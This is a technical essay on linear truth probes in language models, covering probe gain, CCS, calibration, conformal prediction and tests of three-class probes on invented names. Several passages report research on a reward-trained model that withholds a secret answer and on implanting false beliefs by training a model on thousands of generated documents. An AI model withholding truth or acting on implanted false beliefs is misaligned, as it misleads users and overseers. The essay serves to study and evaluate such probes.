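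A credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads is reasonable both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the credence stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to 11/12, or about 0.92, for the unknown coin, assuming every possible bias was equally likely at the start.

The two coins differ in their weight of evidence, meaning how much evidence each credence rests on. A single number between 0 and 1 can't express this, so reporting 0.5 for both coins leaves out how easily each credence could change.

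Confident scores can also be similar while resting on very different evidence. "The city of Riga is in Peru" and "The city of Staakess is located in France" could both receive a credence close to zero. Many texts support the first credence, while the second rests only on the number of countries. One reliable atlas entry placing Staakess in France would raise the credence from 0.5% to nearly 100%, but one stray text placing Riga in Peru should hardly matter. The "neither" label used by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad is partly an attempt to mark this difference. A two-class probe has only one output, so it can't report the difference separately, even if the model's activations contain the information.

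### The inference from confidence to "not truth"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that two-class probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. They take this, together with poor transfer to other datasets, as a sign that the probes follow proxy directions that only partly reflect truth. The part of the argument that rests on confidence needs three premises:

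1. The statement is neither true nor false.
2. A probe that measured truth would give such a statement a middling score.
3. The probe's verdict on the statement is confident.

The conclusion is that the probe doesn't measure truth.

It isn't clear that these statements are neither true nor false, since Russell would call the affirmative ones false. Other claims outside a model's knowledge, such as the result of an election after its training cutoff, are clearly either true or false.

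The expectation of a middling score is the weakest part. Ignorance can justify a credence of 0.5%, as the Staakess calculation shows. Even if a statement has no truth value, it doesn't follow that a probe trained only on true and false statements should score it 0.5.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's test counts a verdict as confident if conformal prediction, a method that turns scores into sets of labels, returns only "true" or only "false". This doesn't measure how certain the model is. The size of a raw score also depends on how the researchers fitted the probe.

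Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion is too broad. A kitchen thermometer that is accurate up to 100°C still measures temperature in the kitchen, even if its reading in a furnace would be meaningless. Similarly, a probe might track truth on settled facts and something else on invented names. But that would make the probe less useful, because the main reason to want one is to use it on claims nobody has checked.

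Better evidence would come from whether the scores lean towards true or false and whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose a probe scored "Staakess is in ..." at 0.9 for each of the 195 countries. The scores would add up to 175.5, but credences about the location of one city can't add up to more than 1, unless the model treated each sentence as separate testimony. If the probe instead scored every affirmative statement false and every negated one true, the scores would fit both Russell's analysis and credence.

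### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a language model works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any meets them well enough.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy under a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where people get the best expected score by reporting their actual credence. One such rule is the Brier score, where the penalty for a reported credence of *x* is (1 − *x*)² if the statement is true and *x*² if it is false.

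Claims that can't be labeled true or false are mostly useless for this test. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude predictions about world events, much of economics and philosophy, and any science that isn't fully settled. Researchers can label an election prediction once the result is in, but a low score for the actual winner may still have been reasonable for a model trained a year earlier. Herrmann and Levinstein do suggest adding one kind of unknowable claim to test calibration. For example, "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" is either true or false, but nobody knows which, so a sensible credence is about 0.5.

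These claims test coherence more directly than any other standard, because researchers can check it without knowing the answers. Credences should obey the rules of probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations of sentences. Nobody knows whether the number of stars is even or odd, but "The number is even or odd" should score near 1. The scores for Goldbach's conjecture and its negation, "Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes", should add up to about 1.

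If a probe fails such a coherence test, that is evidence against its reading credence, once researchers have ruled out ambiguous negations and the effect of testimony. Passing is weaker evidence that it does read credence because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, other properties, such as "believed by most Westerners", could be coherent too.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A representation would fail this requirement if "true" lay in one direction for geography and in the opposite direction for arithmetic, even if a separate probe worked well on each. Anyone who applies a probe trained on cities to claims about capital punishment is relying on uniformity. Incoherent scores on disputed claims can reveal a failure of uniformity, but coherent scores can't confirm that the probe is still measuring the same thing.

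A model uses a representation only if it relies on it when producing text. Researchers test this by changing the activations and observing the output, so they can also run the test on disputed and unknown claims. A highly accurate probe can still fail this test. Jayabahu took the direction that had perfectly recovered the secret bit and added it to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations. At most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the strengths and layers tested. A larger change to the activations had more effect in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, but it may only have biased that model towards one answer.

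Herrmann and Levinstein set aside how a model's beliefs should change as it receives new information, but researchers would need to study such changes to detect weight of evidence. They could add an atlas entry to the prompt and compare the probe's scores before and after. If the probe measures credence, an entry for Staakess should change its score a lot, while an entry for Riga should barely change the score for the claim that Riga is in Latvia.

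## Why a probe trained on true and false statements gives extreme or middling scores

A linear probe scores the claim about Staakess with the same calculation it uses for the one about Riga, and that calculation does not check whether the activation vector resembles those in the training data. The score for an unfamiliar statement depends on where its activations fall along the truth direction and how steeply the probe converts that position into a number between 0 and 1.

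### How a probe scores an unfamiliar statement

A linear probe's score depends only on how far a statement's vector lies along the truth direction. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, the vector can differ from the training data in 4,095 independent directions at right angles to it without changing the score.

Suppose each statement is represented by two numbers and the truth direction runs along the first, with true statements at (2, 0) and false ones at (−2, 0). A statement about something unknown to the model might sit at (0.5, 30), far from both groups. Its projection onto the truth direction is +0.5, the same as for a statement at (0.5, 0), because the projection ignores the second number.

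The probe multiplies this projection by a number called the gain, and the sigmoid turns the product into a score. The table shows the results for gains of 1 and 5.

| Statement | Projection | Score with gain 1 | Score with gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +2 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Unknown | +0.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| False | −2 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |

The two probes put every statement on the same side of the boundary and in the same order, so their accuracy and AUROC are identical. But one gives the unknown statement a middling score and the other gives it an extreme score, even though both use the same information from the activations.

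### Why easy training data raise the gain

In logistic regression, the gain is the length of the weight vector, which is set during training. A true statement with a projection of +2 adds ln(1 + e^(−2*g*)) to the total error, where *g* is the gain. That is 0.127 for a gain of 1 and 0.00005 for a gain of 5. If a boundary separates the training statements perfectly, raising the gain always reduces the error, so there is no best value. In practice, the gain stops rising because the researcher penalizes large weights or ends the training run.

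Exceptions in the data would keep the gain low. Suppose one in ten of the statements at +2 is false and one in ten of those at −2 is true. A high gain would add a large penalty for each exception, so the best value is about 1.1. Statements at +2 then score 0.9, and the unknown statement scores 0.63. Researchers have good reasons to train on clean, settled facts, but such data are the most likely to produce extreme scores for statements only slightly off the boundary.

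The gain of a difference-of-means probe depends on the scale of the activations, because the probe isn't fitted to minimise an error. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), which studies how a preceding premise changes probe outputs, passes such a projection through a sigmoid and assumes that the result approximates the model's degree of belief. In the example above, the two class averages are 4 apart, so the weight vector has length 4. The unknown statement gets a raw score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, or 0.88 after the sigmoid. If all the activations were twice as large, the weight vector and the projection would both double. The raw score would then be 8 and the sigmoid output 0.9997, even though the statement would still be unknown to the model.

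Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad remove this dependence on scale by adjusting the direction for the spread within each class. If true and false statements are equally common and form bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 around +2 and −2, the adjusted score for the unknown statement is also 0.88. This means that 88% of the true and false statements at +0.5 are true. But a statement about an invented city may come from neither bell curve, and then the 88% doesn't apply to it.

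### When falsehood is only a lack of support

In the example so far, the unknown statement falls between the true and false ones. A real model may or may not place it there, depending on how it represents falsehood.

Suppose a model records support for a claim and support against it as two separate amounts. A true statement might have the amounts (4, 0), a false one (0, 4) and an unknown one (0, 0). A probe that subtracts the second amount from the first gives raw scores of 4, −4 and 0, so the unknown statement gets a final score of exactly 0.5.

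Now suppose the model records only support for a claim. True statements have 4 units of support, while false and unknown statements have none. The boundary is halfway, at 2, so the unknown statement gets a raw score of −2, the same as a false one. With a gain of 5, the probe would score it 0.00005, although the model has no evidence against it. "Staakess is not in France" would get the same low score, because the model has no support for that either. If the model instead recorded only conflict with what it has learned, unknown statements would score the same as true ones.

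Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked for signs of such unevenness by training one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others. They reasoned that the two probes' directions would be opposite if truth and falsehood were two ends of one axis. The directions were not fully opposite. For the three-class method that the researchers propose, the effective rank of the two directions, which measures how many independent directions a set of vectors spans, averaged 1.93. A single axis would give 1 and two perpendicular directions would give 2.

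This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both probes also had to separate their class from statements about invented things. If true, false and "neither" statements sit at the three corners of an equilateral triangle, truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of a single axis. But the direction that best separates the true corner from the other two is 120 degrees away from the direction that best separates the false corner. Two equally long vectors at that angle have an effective rank of about 1.93 on the usual definition. One truth axis and one feature that marks unfamiliar names would therefore be enough to produce the reported figure.

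### How CCS penalises a middling score

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) pushes scores towards the extremes without using any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the method. They write each yes–no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻). They subtract the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting which answer the text contains. Then they train a linear probe with a sigmoid to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

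loss = (*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

Here *p* is the probe's score. The squared difference is the consistency term, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would also make this term zero. Burns and colleagues call this a degenerate solution and add the squared minimum, or confidence term, to rule it out.

After training, CCS answers a question by averaging *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). The table shows the loss and the averaged answer for four pairs of scores.

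| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 |

For the question "Will the next toss of this fair coin land heads?", the right scores are 0.5 and 0.5. The confidence term in CCS gives them a loss of 0.25, the highest possible for any pair that adds up to 1, so leaning towards either heads or tails would lower the loss.

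Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. By that principle, the claim that a coin will land heads is either true or false, but this gives no reason to be confident about which side will come up.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) treats the consistency term as a measure of incoherence and the confidence term as a push for decisiveness. It points out that a 50% belief about a coin toss can be perfectly coherent, but still favours decisive probes because they give more information about the model's internal state. This is a reasonable defence of the confidence term for clear-cut questions, the kind Burns and colleagues studied. They left calibration and questions without clear-cut answers to future work. A later version of CCS adds an "uncertain" class.

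The confidence term also raises the gain. If a question's two versions have projections of +2 and −2, raising the gain from 1 to 5 reduces the loss from 0.014 to about 0.000000002. As with logistic regression, a probe that already separates its training pairs can always reduce its loss by giving more extreme scores.

### Averages and pairs of scores

A probe can average 0.5 over many unknown statements without giving any of them a middling score, for example by scoring half of them at 0.95 and half at 0.05. A probe that scores every statement at 0.5 has the same average, but only the first probe confidently classifies the statements as true or false. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to report the distribution of the scores, or at least the share in a middle band such as 0.25 to 0.75.

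An average score of 0.5 can come from extreme scores when a dataset has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, such as the 876 of each about invented cities. A probe that scored all the affirmative statements at 0.05 and all the negated ones at 0.95 would average 0.5. So would a probe that did the reverse, scoring every invented location as true.

If a probe reads credence, its scores for a statement and its negation should normally add up to about 1. A CCS-style average hides failures of this test because it gives 0.5 whether both scores are 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. A model that records only support would produce two scores of 0.1.

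The gain complicates this test too. A sigmoid gives two scores that add up to 1 only if the raw scores are equal and opposite. Suppose a claim and its negation both have a projection of +0.5. Their scores add up to 1.24 with a gain of 1, which looks like a small inconsistency, but to 1.85 with a gain of 5. When the projections are on opposite sides of the boundary, a high gain can hide an inconsistency instead. Projections of +0.5 and −0.3 are unequal in size, but with a gain of 20 the scores are almost exactly 1 and 0, so the pair looks coherent. Comparing the raw scores as well is safer.

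A probe's scores for a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but even a clear failure of this negation test doesn't show whether the fault lies in the probe or the model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model trained on incoherent text can't be expected to have credences in a claim and its negation that add up to exactly 1. If the text is incoherent enough, both credences may exceed 50%, and a probe that measured them perfectly would fail the test.

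Wording can also cause a mismatch. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether the probability judgements of seven frontier models agree with each other across related questions. It separates variation caused by rewording a question from incoherence that persists across rewordings. In every model, large inconsistencies were a sign of inaccurate answers. The study examines the models' stated answers, but researchers could separate the two for probes in the same way by scoring several paraphrases of a claim and of its negation.

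### Calibration

Researchers need known answers to check calibration, but not to check coherence. They group labelled statements by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its statements that are true. They usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. A sigmoid can't close this gap by itself, because it contains no information about how often statements with a given score are true.

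The standard fix, Platt scaling, fits a new gain and offset to labelled statements held out from the probe's training. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for medical question answering ranked correct statements above incorrect ones well, but their expected calibration error averaged 0.341 across 16 combinations of model and writing style. Platt scaling reduced the average to 0.135, but 15 of the 16 combinations still had an error above 0.05, the conventional limit for good calibration. For one model, the best cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the text, so a score of 0.5 had no fixed meaning.

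The repair also works for probes with more than two labels. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) converts a three-class probe's raw scores into probabilities for true, false and neither, and fits a separate conversion for each probe.

Some probes are well calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's forecasts would turn out correct. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the confidence the model stated in words. Both ranked the forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. Forecasts that look equally promising can succeed or fail, so this kind of training data contains the exceptions that limit a probe's gain. This may partly explain the probe's good calibration.

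Older results fit the same explanation. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both very weak models by current standards. Most disagreements between probe and answer occurred where the probe or the model was uncertain, and confident contradictions were common on only one of the three datasets. Other researchers had suggested that models "lie" when the two disagree. On GPT-J, the probe was 62.5% accurate on a set of general yes-no questions, compared with 61.8% for direct answers. On a set of factual claims, the figures were 71.0% and 50.4%.

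Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. The probes had been fitted to hard questions that they often got wrong, which again limits the gain. The comparison also favoured the probes because they learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on the same kind of data, its direct answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

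Even if a probe is well calibrated, a score of 0.5 could come from an uncertain model or a weak probe. For example, a useless probe that always returns 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on a dataset where half the statements are true.

A more direct way to interpret a middling score is to test the probe on settled claims about the same subject. Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities gives 0.5 to a claim about an untested drug. If it also gives about 0.5 to well-known true and false claims about drugs, the probe is weak on that subject. If it scores the true ones near 1 and the false ones near 0, the middling score is more likely to reflect the model's uncertainty about the untested drug.

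### Calibrated scores can still be incoherent

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use the same kind of constant score to argue that calibration is the wrong main standard for a model's confidence. They add that calibration depends on both the score and the dataset. A score can be calibrated on a whole benchmark and badly wrong on one topic within it.

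Matta and colleagues propose testing whether scores behave like probabilities, using a set of tests called CoherenceBench. One test uses questions with two steps, such as "What is the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born?" They also ask the second step separately with the first answer supplied, as in "What is the capital of Poland?" Anyone who answers the full question correctly must know the answer to the second step, so confidence in the full question should never be higher than confidence in the second step.

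Matta and colleagues applied the tests to three ways of measuring the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- Verbal confidence is the probability that the model states in words.
- Logit-based confidence is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked to verify its own answer.
- SliCK samples 16 answers and takes the share that agree.

SliCK was the best calibrated, with an error of 0.251, against 0.778 for verbal confidence and 0.700 for logit-based confidence. This error averages squared gaps, so the figures aren't directly comparable with ECE. SliCK also separated right from wrong answers best, with an AUROC of 0.825. However, it gave the full question a higher confidence than the question's last step in 31.0% of cases.

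Verbal confidence broke the rule in only 4.9% of cases, mostly because it was nearly always close to 1, which left little room for one score to exceed another. A different test checked whether the confidences in different answers to the same question added up to 1, as they should. Verbal confidences missed that total by about 5 on average.

The finding that calibrated scores are incoherent needs some qualification. The best-calibrated of the three methods still had an error of 0.251, which is not good calibration. Two estimates from 16 samples each will also sometimes come out in the wrong order by chance, although Matta and colleagues attribute the violations to the model. None of the three methods reads activations, so the figures can't be applied to truth probes. The warning about scores near the extremes is still relevant, because a probe with a high gain can pass a coherence test for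 the same reason that verbal confidence did.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use split conformal prediction to avoid interpreting the sigmoid's output. This method chooses a new statement's set of labels by comparing the statement's score with the scores of labelled statements held back from training.

For a two-class probe, exp(−*y* · *s*) measures how badly a label fits a statement, where *s* is the raw score and *y* is 1 for "true" and −1 for "false". A value above 1 means that the statement lies on the wrong side of the boundary for that label. Suppose a calibration set holds nine statements, all on the correct side of the boundary, at distances of 0.3, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0. A new statement about something unknown has a raw score of +0.5.

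1. Try the label "true". The misfit is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. One of the nine calibration statements fits its own label at least as badly, the one at 0.3, whose misfit is 0.74.
2. Count the new statement along with that one and divide by ten, the total number of statements. This gives a *p*-value of 2/10 = 0.2.
3. Try the label "false". The misfit is exp(0.5), or 1.65. No calibration statement fits that badly, so the *p*-value is 1/10 = 0.1.
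4. Keep every label whose *p*-value is above 0.1, the limit that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use. Only "true" remains, and the probe returns a confident verdict.

If the closest calibration statement had been at 0.8 instead of 0.3, "true" would also have had a *p*-value of 0.1, so the set would have been empty and the probe would have abstained. If the closest one had been 0.7 on the wrong side, both labels would have remained in the set, and the probe would again have abstained. The verdict on the same unknown statement therefore depends on the calibration statements nearest the boundary.

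Conformal prediction solves the problem of gain, because multiplying all the raw scores by 5 leaves the order of the misfits, and therefore the label sets, unchanged. It also guarantees that the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new statements could have been drawn from the same pool as the calibration statements.

For the two-class probes, the calibration set holds only true and false statements. Suppose we test such a probe on 1,000 more of these statements, and at least 900 of its prediction sets contain the right label. If we then add 1,000 statements about invented cities, the probe might abstain on all of them or call them all true. The coverage guarantee would still hold either way, because it covers only statements like those in the calibration set.

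Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad expect a probe that captures truth to give statements about invented entities an empty set, containing neither "true" nor "false", and they describe empty sets as a sign that a statement is too unusual to classify. But their formula doesn't flag statements with unusually extreme scores. A statement with a raw score of +50, far beyond anything in the calibration set, has almost no misfit with "true" and gets a *p*-value of 1 for that label. When the calibration data are well separated, only statements close to the boundary get an empty set. So when their two-class probes confidently label statements about invented entities, this shows that the projections of those statements fall away from the boundary, and it doesn't violate the method's guarantees.

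The three-class probe includes "neither" statements in its calibration set, so the guarantee extends to them, but only as an average over all three labels. About 24% of the statements in the city dataset are "neither", and a probe could miss 41% of those and still reach 90% overall if it made no other errors. The guarantee also applies only to statements like those in the calibration set. The "neither" statements there are all about invented places, so the guarantee doesn't cover claims about next year's election or capital punishment.

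## Whether the third class marks missing knowledge or unfamiliar names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained their three-class probe, sAwMIL, to separate statements about invented things from true and false ones. They interpret the third class as a sign that the model has too little support for a verdict. But every statement in that class contains made-up names, such as Staakess and Marbate, so a probe could also sort the statements correctly by reacting to the names. At least three features would do the job:

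- Missing support: the model has nothing that favours the statement or its denial.
- Unknown name: the model doesn't recognise the thing that the statement is about.
- Odd spelling: the name contains letter combinations that are rare in the model's training text.

The features for missing knowledge and unfamiliar names may be connected. People who don't recognise a city's name usually conclude that they don't know where it is, and a language model might compute something similar. The difference still matters, because a probe that only detects unfamiliar names could confidently classify unanswerable claims about familiar things as true or false.

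### Statements that would tell them apart

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about invented cities, drugs and words, and in these invented-entity datasets all three features occur together. The table lists statements that have some but not all of them, with the label that a three-class probe should return if it relied on only one feature.

| Statement | Missing support | Unknown name | Odd spelling |
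|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Székesfehérvár is in Hungary", for a model that knows this | True | True | Neither |
| A claim about a real town with an ordinary name that the model has never met | Neither | Neither | True or false |
| "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" | Neither | True or false | True or false |
| "The city of Staakess is located in France" | Neither, or false if the model knows French cities well | Neither | Neither |
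| The same claim, after an atlas entry that places Staakess in France | True | Neither, unless one mention makes the name known | Neither |

The claim about the Milky Way is the most important test for anyone who wants to use such a probe on forecasts or disputed questions, because these usually involve familiar names.

The invented-entity datasets can't be used for most of these tests, because they pair invented cities with invented countries and invented drugs with invented diseases. Other experiments come closer by using names from fiction, changing what a model has learned, or asking about real people and cities that the model may or may not know.

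### Fictional names and invented names

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added statements from fiction to the invented-entity datasets. Two examples are "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and "Snozzberry is a type of berry". A model has probably read about both, although neither exists. The names come from lists of fictional towns, diseases and drugs, from Roald Dahl's made-up words, and from the constructed languages Dothraki and Na'vi. Dies and colleagues labelled all of these statements "neither", including those that are true in their own story, because they wanted "true" to mean true of the real world.

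They also tried to control for spelling. Their name generator builds words based on how often one letter follows another in a source list. They used the real names in the data to generate one set of invented names, including the city of Norminsk, and the fictional names to generate a second set, including Eustapor.

To check whether the fictional names were more familiar, Dies and colleagues measured the average probability that each model assigned to the key terms in a statement. For Qwen2.5-72B, this was 0.231 for true city statements, 0.174 for fictional ones and 0.018 for both invented sets. The contrast is much weaker in medicine, at 0.075 for fictional statements and 0.039 for invented ones, so the medical data are a poorer test of familiarity. Some of the contrast for cities may also come from the real places where fictional towns are set, such as the Pacific for Bikini Bottom and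 Rhode Island for Quahog.

A bigger problem is that fictional statements differ from invented ones in both name familiarity and support, which makes it hard to tell whether missing support or unknown names explain the result. The model's training data probably included both the name Bikini Bottom and the claim that the city is under the Pacific. A cleaner test would use a claim that the stories leave open, such as "Bikini Bottom has an even number of houses". The name would be just as familiar, but the model would have no support for an answer.

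### Relabelling invented statements as true

Dies and colleagues didn't set out to identify what the third class measures. Their method, P-StaT (short for Perturbation Stability of Truth), tests how much a set of truth judgements changes when some "neither" statements count as true. For probes, it works as follows:

1. Train a probe to separate true statements from everything else: false, fictional and invented statements, plus random vectors with roughly the same statistics as real activations.
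2. Train it again with one of the other groups, such as the invented statements, relabelled as true.
3. Apply both versions to the same held-out true statements.
4. Calculate the retraction rate, which is the share of the true statements accepted by the original probe that the retrained one rejects.

The experiment used sAwMIL as the probe on 21 open models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters. Median retraction rates were below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicine and 0.08 for word definitions.

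A parallel test used prompts. The researchers put 100 statements from one group in front of a true statement and asked the model whether that statement was true, false or neither. A retraction here means that the model answered "true" without the extra text and something else with it. The rates were far higher:

| Text placed before the question | Cities, median rate | Words, median rate |
|---|---|---|
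| Invented, with letter pairs from real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with letter pairs from fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, only claims true in their story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The two tests change different things, so their results don't show that a model's internal judgements are stable while its answers are fragile. The probe test changes only the labels used to train the probe, and the model's activations stay the same. In the prompting test, the model reads 100 new sentences. A long run of sentences about unknown places may make it more likely to answer "neither", whatever the next sentence is about.

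### Why the retrained probe hardly moves

A linear probe can fit a relabelled group with little or no loss of accuracy if some feature sets that group apart. Suppose true statements are at (2, 0), false ones at (−2, 0) and invented ones at (0, 5). The first coordinate separates true from false, and the second is large only for invented statements.

The original probe could use the rule "first number minus 1". True statements would score +1, false ones −3 and invented ones −1, so only the true ones would score above zero. After the relabelling, the probe could use "first number plus second number minus 1". This raises the invented statements to +4 and leaves the scores of the true and false ones unchanged, so the retraction rate is zero.

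A low retraction rate doesn't show whether the second number reflects missing support, an unknown name or odd spelling, because the result would be the same in each case.

The random vectors make this clearer. The next table gives retraction rates for sAwMIL, calculated from the counts Dies and colleagues report for all 21 models combined.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicine | Words |
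|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter pairs from real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, with letter pairs from fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

In medicine and word definitions, relabelling random vectors produced about the same retraction rate as relabelling invented statements. Random vectors have no names, spelling or meaning, so we can learn very little from a retraction rate of this size about how a model represents the statements in a group.

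Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements generally disturb truth judgements more than familiar ones. The prompting results support this for cities and words. The probe results vary by domain, and for cities they show the reverse order. There, relabelling the fictional statements disturbed the probe's judgements more than twice as much as relabelling either invented set. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the order is inconsistent and that small absolute differences can change it.

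The choice of probe matters more than any of these differences. With a difference-of-means probe on the same models, relabelling the random vectors made the probe reject 40% of the true city statements it had accepted, 54% of the medical ones and 79% of the word definitions. This probe uses the average of each class, so relabelling a group immediately shifts its direction. Dies and colleagues attribute the large shifts to the probe rather than to the models. The small shifts with sAwMIL may likewise largely reflect how easily that probe's boundary moves.

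### Signs that spelling plays a part

In the same counts, the true statements that a probe first rejected but accepted after retraining are a better clue about the third class. Across the 21 models, the original probes wrongly rejected 1,622 true medical statements. Relabelling the invented statements with letter pairs from real names recovered 844 of these (52%). Relabelling those with letter pairs from fictional names recovered only 377 (23%), and random vectors recovered 14%.

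Each of the two invented medical sets has 1,000 statements, and the models have no more support for one set than for the other. Missing support therefore can't easily explain why relabelling one set as true recovered more than twice as many true statements as relabelling the other, but differences in spelling can. Whichever set the researchers relabelled, they kept the other in the "not true" class, so retraining pushed the probe to separate the two. If it learned to treat realistic letter pairs in names as a sign of truth, it would also accept more statements about real drugs and diseases.

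This shows at most that the activations contain spelling information and that this information can affect where a truth boundary falls. An ordinary three-class probe puts all the invented statements in one class, so the differences between the two spelling patterns are less useful for classification. The probe could still use any unusual features that both sets share.

Dies and colleagues also looked for themes among the true statements that lost their label, by grouping them by their activations and asking Claude Sonnet 4 to describe each group. Its descriptions mentioned rare or obscure concepts for 15 of the 21 models, and ambiguous names such as Lima, Ohio, for 10. In four models, one group consisted of cities, including Székesfehérvár, whose names look unusual in English, which is what the spelling explanation would predict. But the researchers had instructed Claude to consider rarity,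 ambiguity and familiarity, so these themes are unsurprising, and they call the analysis exploratory.

### Changing what the model has learned

All the comparisons so far use different statements, which always differ in more than one way. Another approach is to keep the statement the same and change the model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* by training models on documents that assert a false claim as fact.

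They first described, over several paragraphs, a world in which the claim holds. Another model then wrote textbooks, news articles, academic papers and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 claims, usually one at a time, in four categories:

- Events after the training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
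- Earlier events that the model might have read about, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- Blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions. For each implanted claim, Slocum and colleagues gave the probe the same question with two answers, the implanted one and the real one. They counted a success only if the probe scored the implanted answer as true and the real answer as false.

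After the document training, the probe's classifications often flipped in every category except the blatant errors. Both answers were to the same question, so an unfamiliar subject can't explain the change. The truth score evidently depends on something the model has learned about the claim.

The probe could still be tracking plausibility or majority assertion, because the experiment changes both along with the model's evidence for a claim. Thousands of documents repeating a claim give the model more evidence for it, if the documents are taken at face value, but they also make the sentence more likely as text and increase the share of training documents that assert it.

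Slocum and colleagues found that system prompts also moved the truth scores, without any extra training. They had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one. But the prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it or when they were told to rely on common sense, while the trained models mostly kept it. A truth score can therefore rise for a claim that the model abandons when challenged.

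Training did not fully instil the blatant errors. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked, on most measures of the model's behaviour. The model's existing knowledge apparently interferes with learning a new claim.

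Slocum and colleagues also ran a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one model and added 20 topics that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes still classified most implanted falsehoods as false, but not the claims about events after the cutoff or three of the five about earlier events.

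A probe's ability to recognise an implanted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. When the researchers split one of these probes into simpler features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how ordinary a text was. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages, and the probe may have picked up on that. Invented names raise a similar problem, because a probe could respond to a by-product of how researchers made the material instead of the property they care about.

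Document training could also separate the three explanations of the third class. One copy of a model would learn from documents that place Staakess in France. A second copy would read the name just as often, in documents that never give the city's location or allow the model to work it out. A three-class probe would then score "The city of Staakess is located in France" in both copies:

- If the third class marks missing support, the statement should become true in the first copy and stay "neither" in the second.
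- If it marks unknown names, the statement should leave the third class in both copies.
- If it marks odd spelling, the statement should stay "neither" in both, unless repeated reading makes the spelling seem ordinary.

Slocum and colleagues' models typically began to answer in line with an implanted claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which gives an idea of the scale required.

### Predicting a wrong answer from the question

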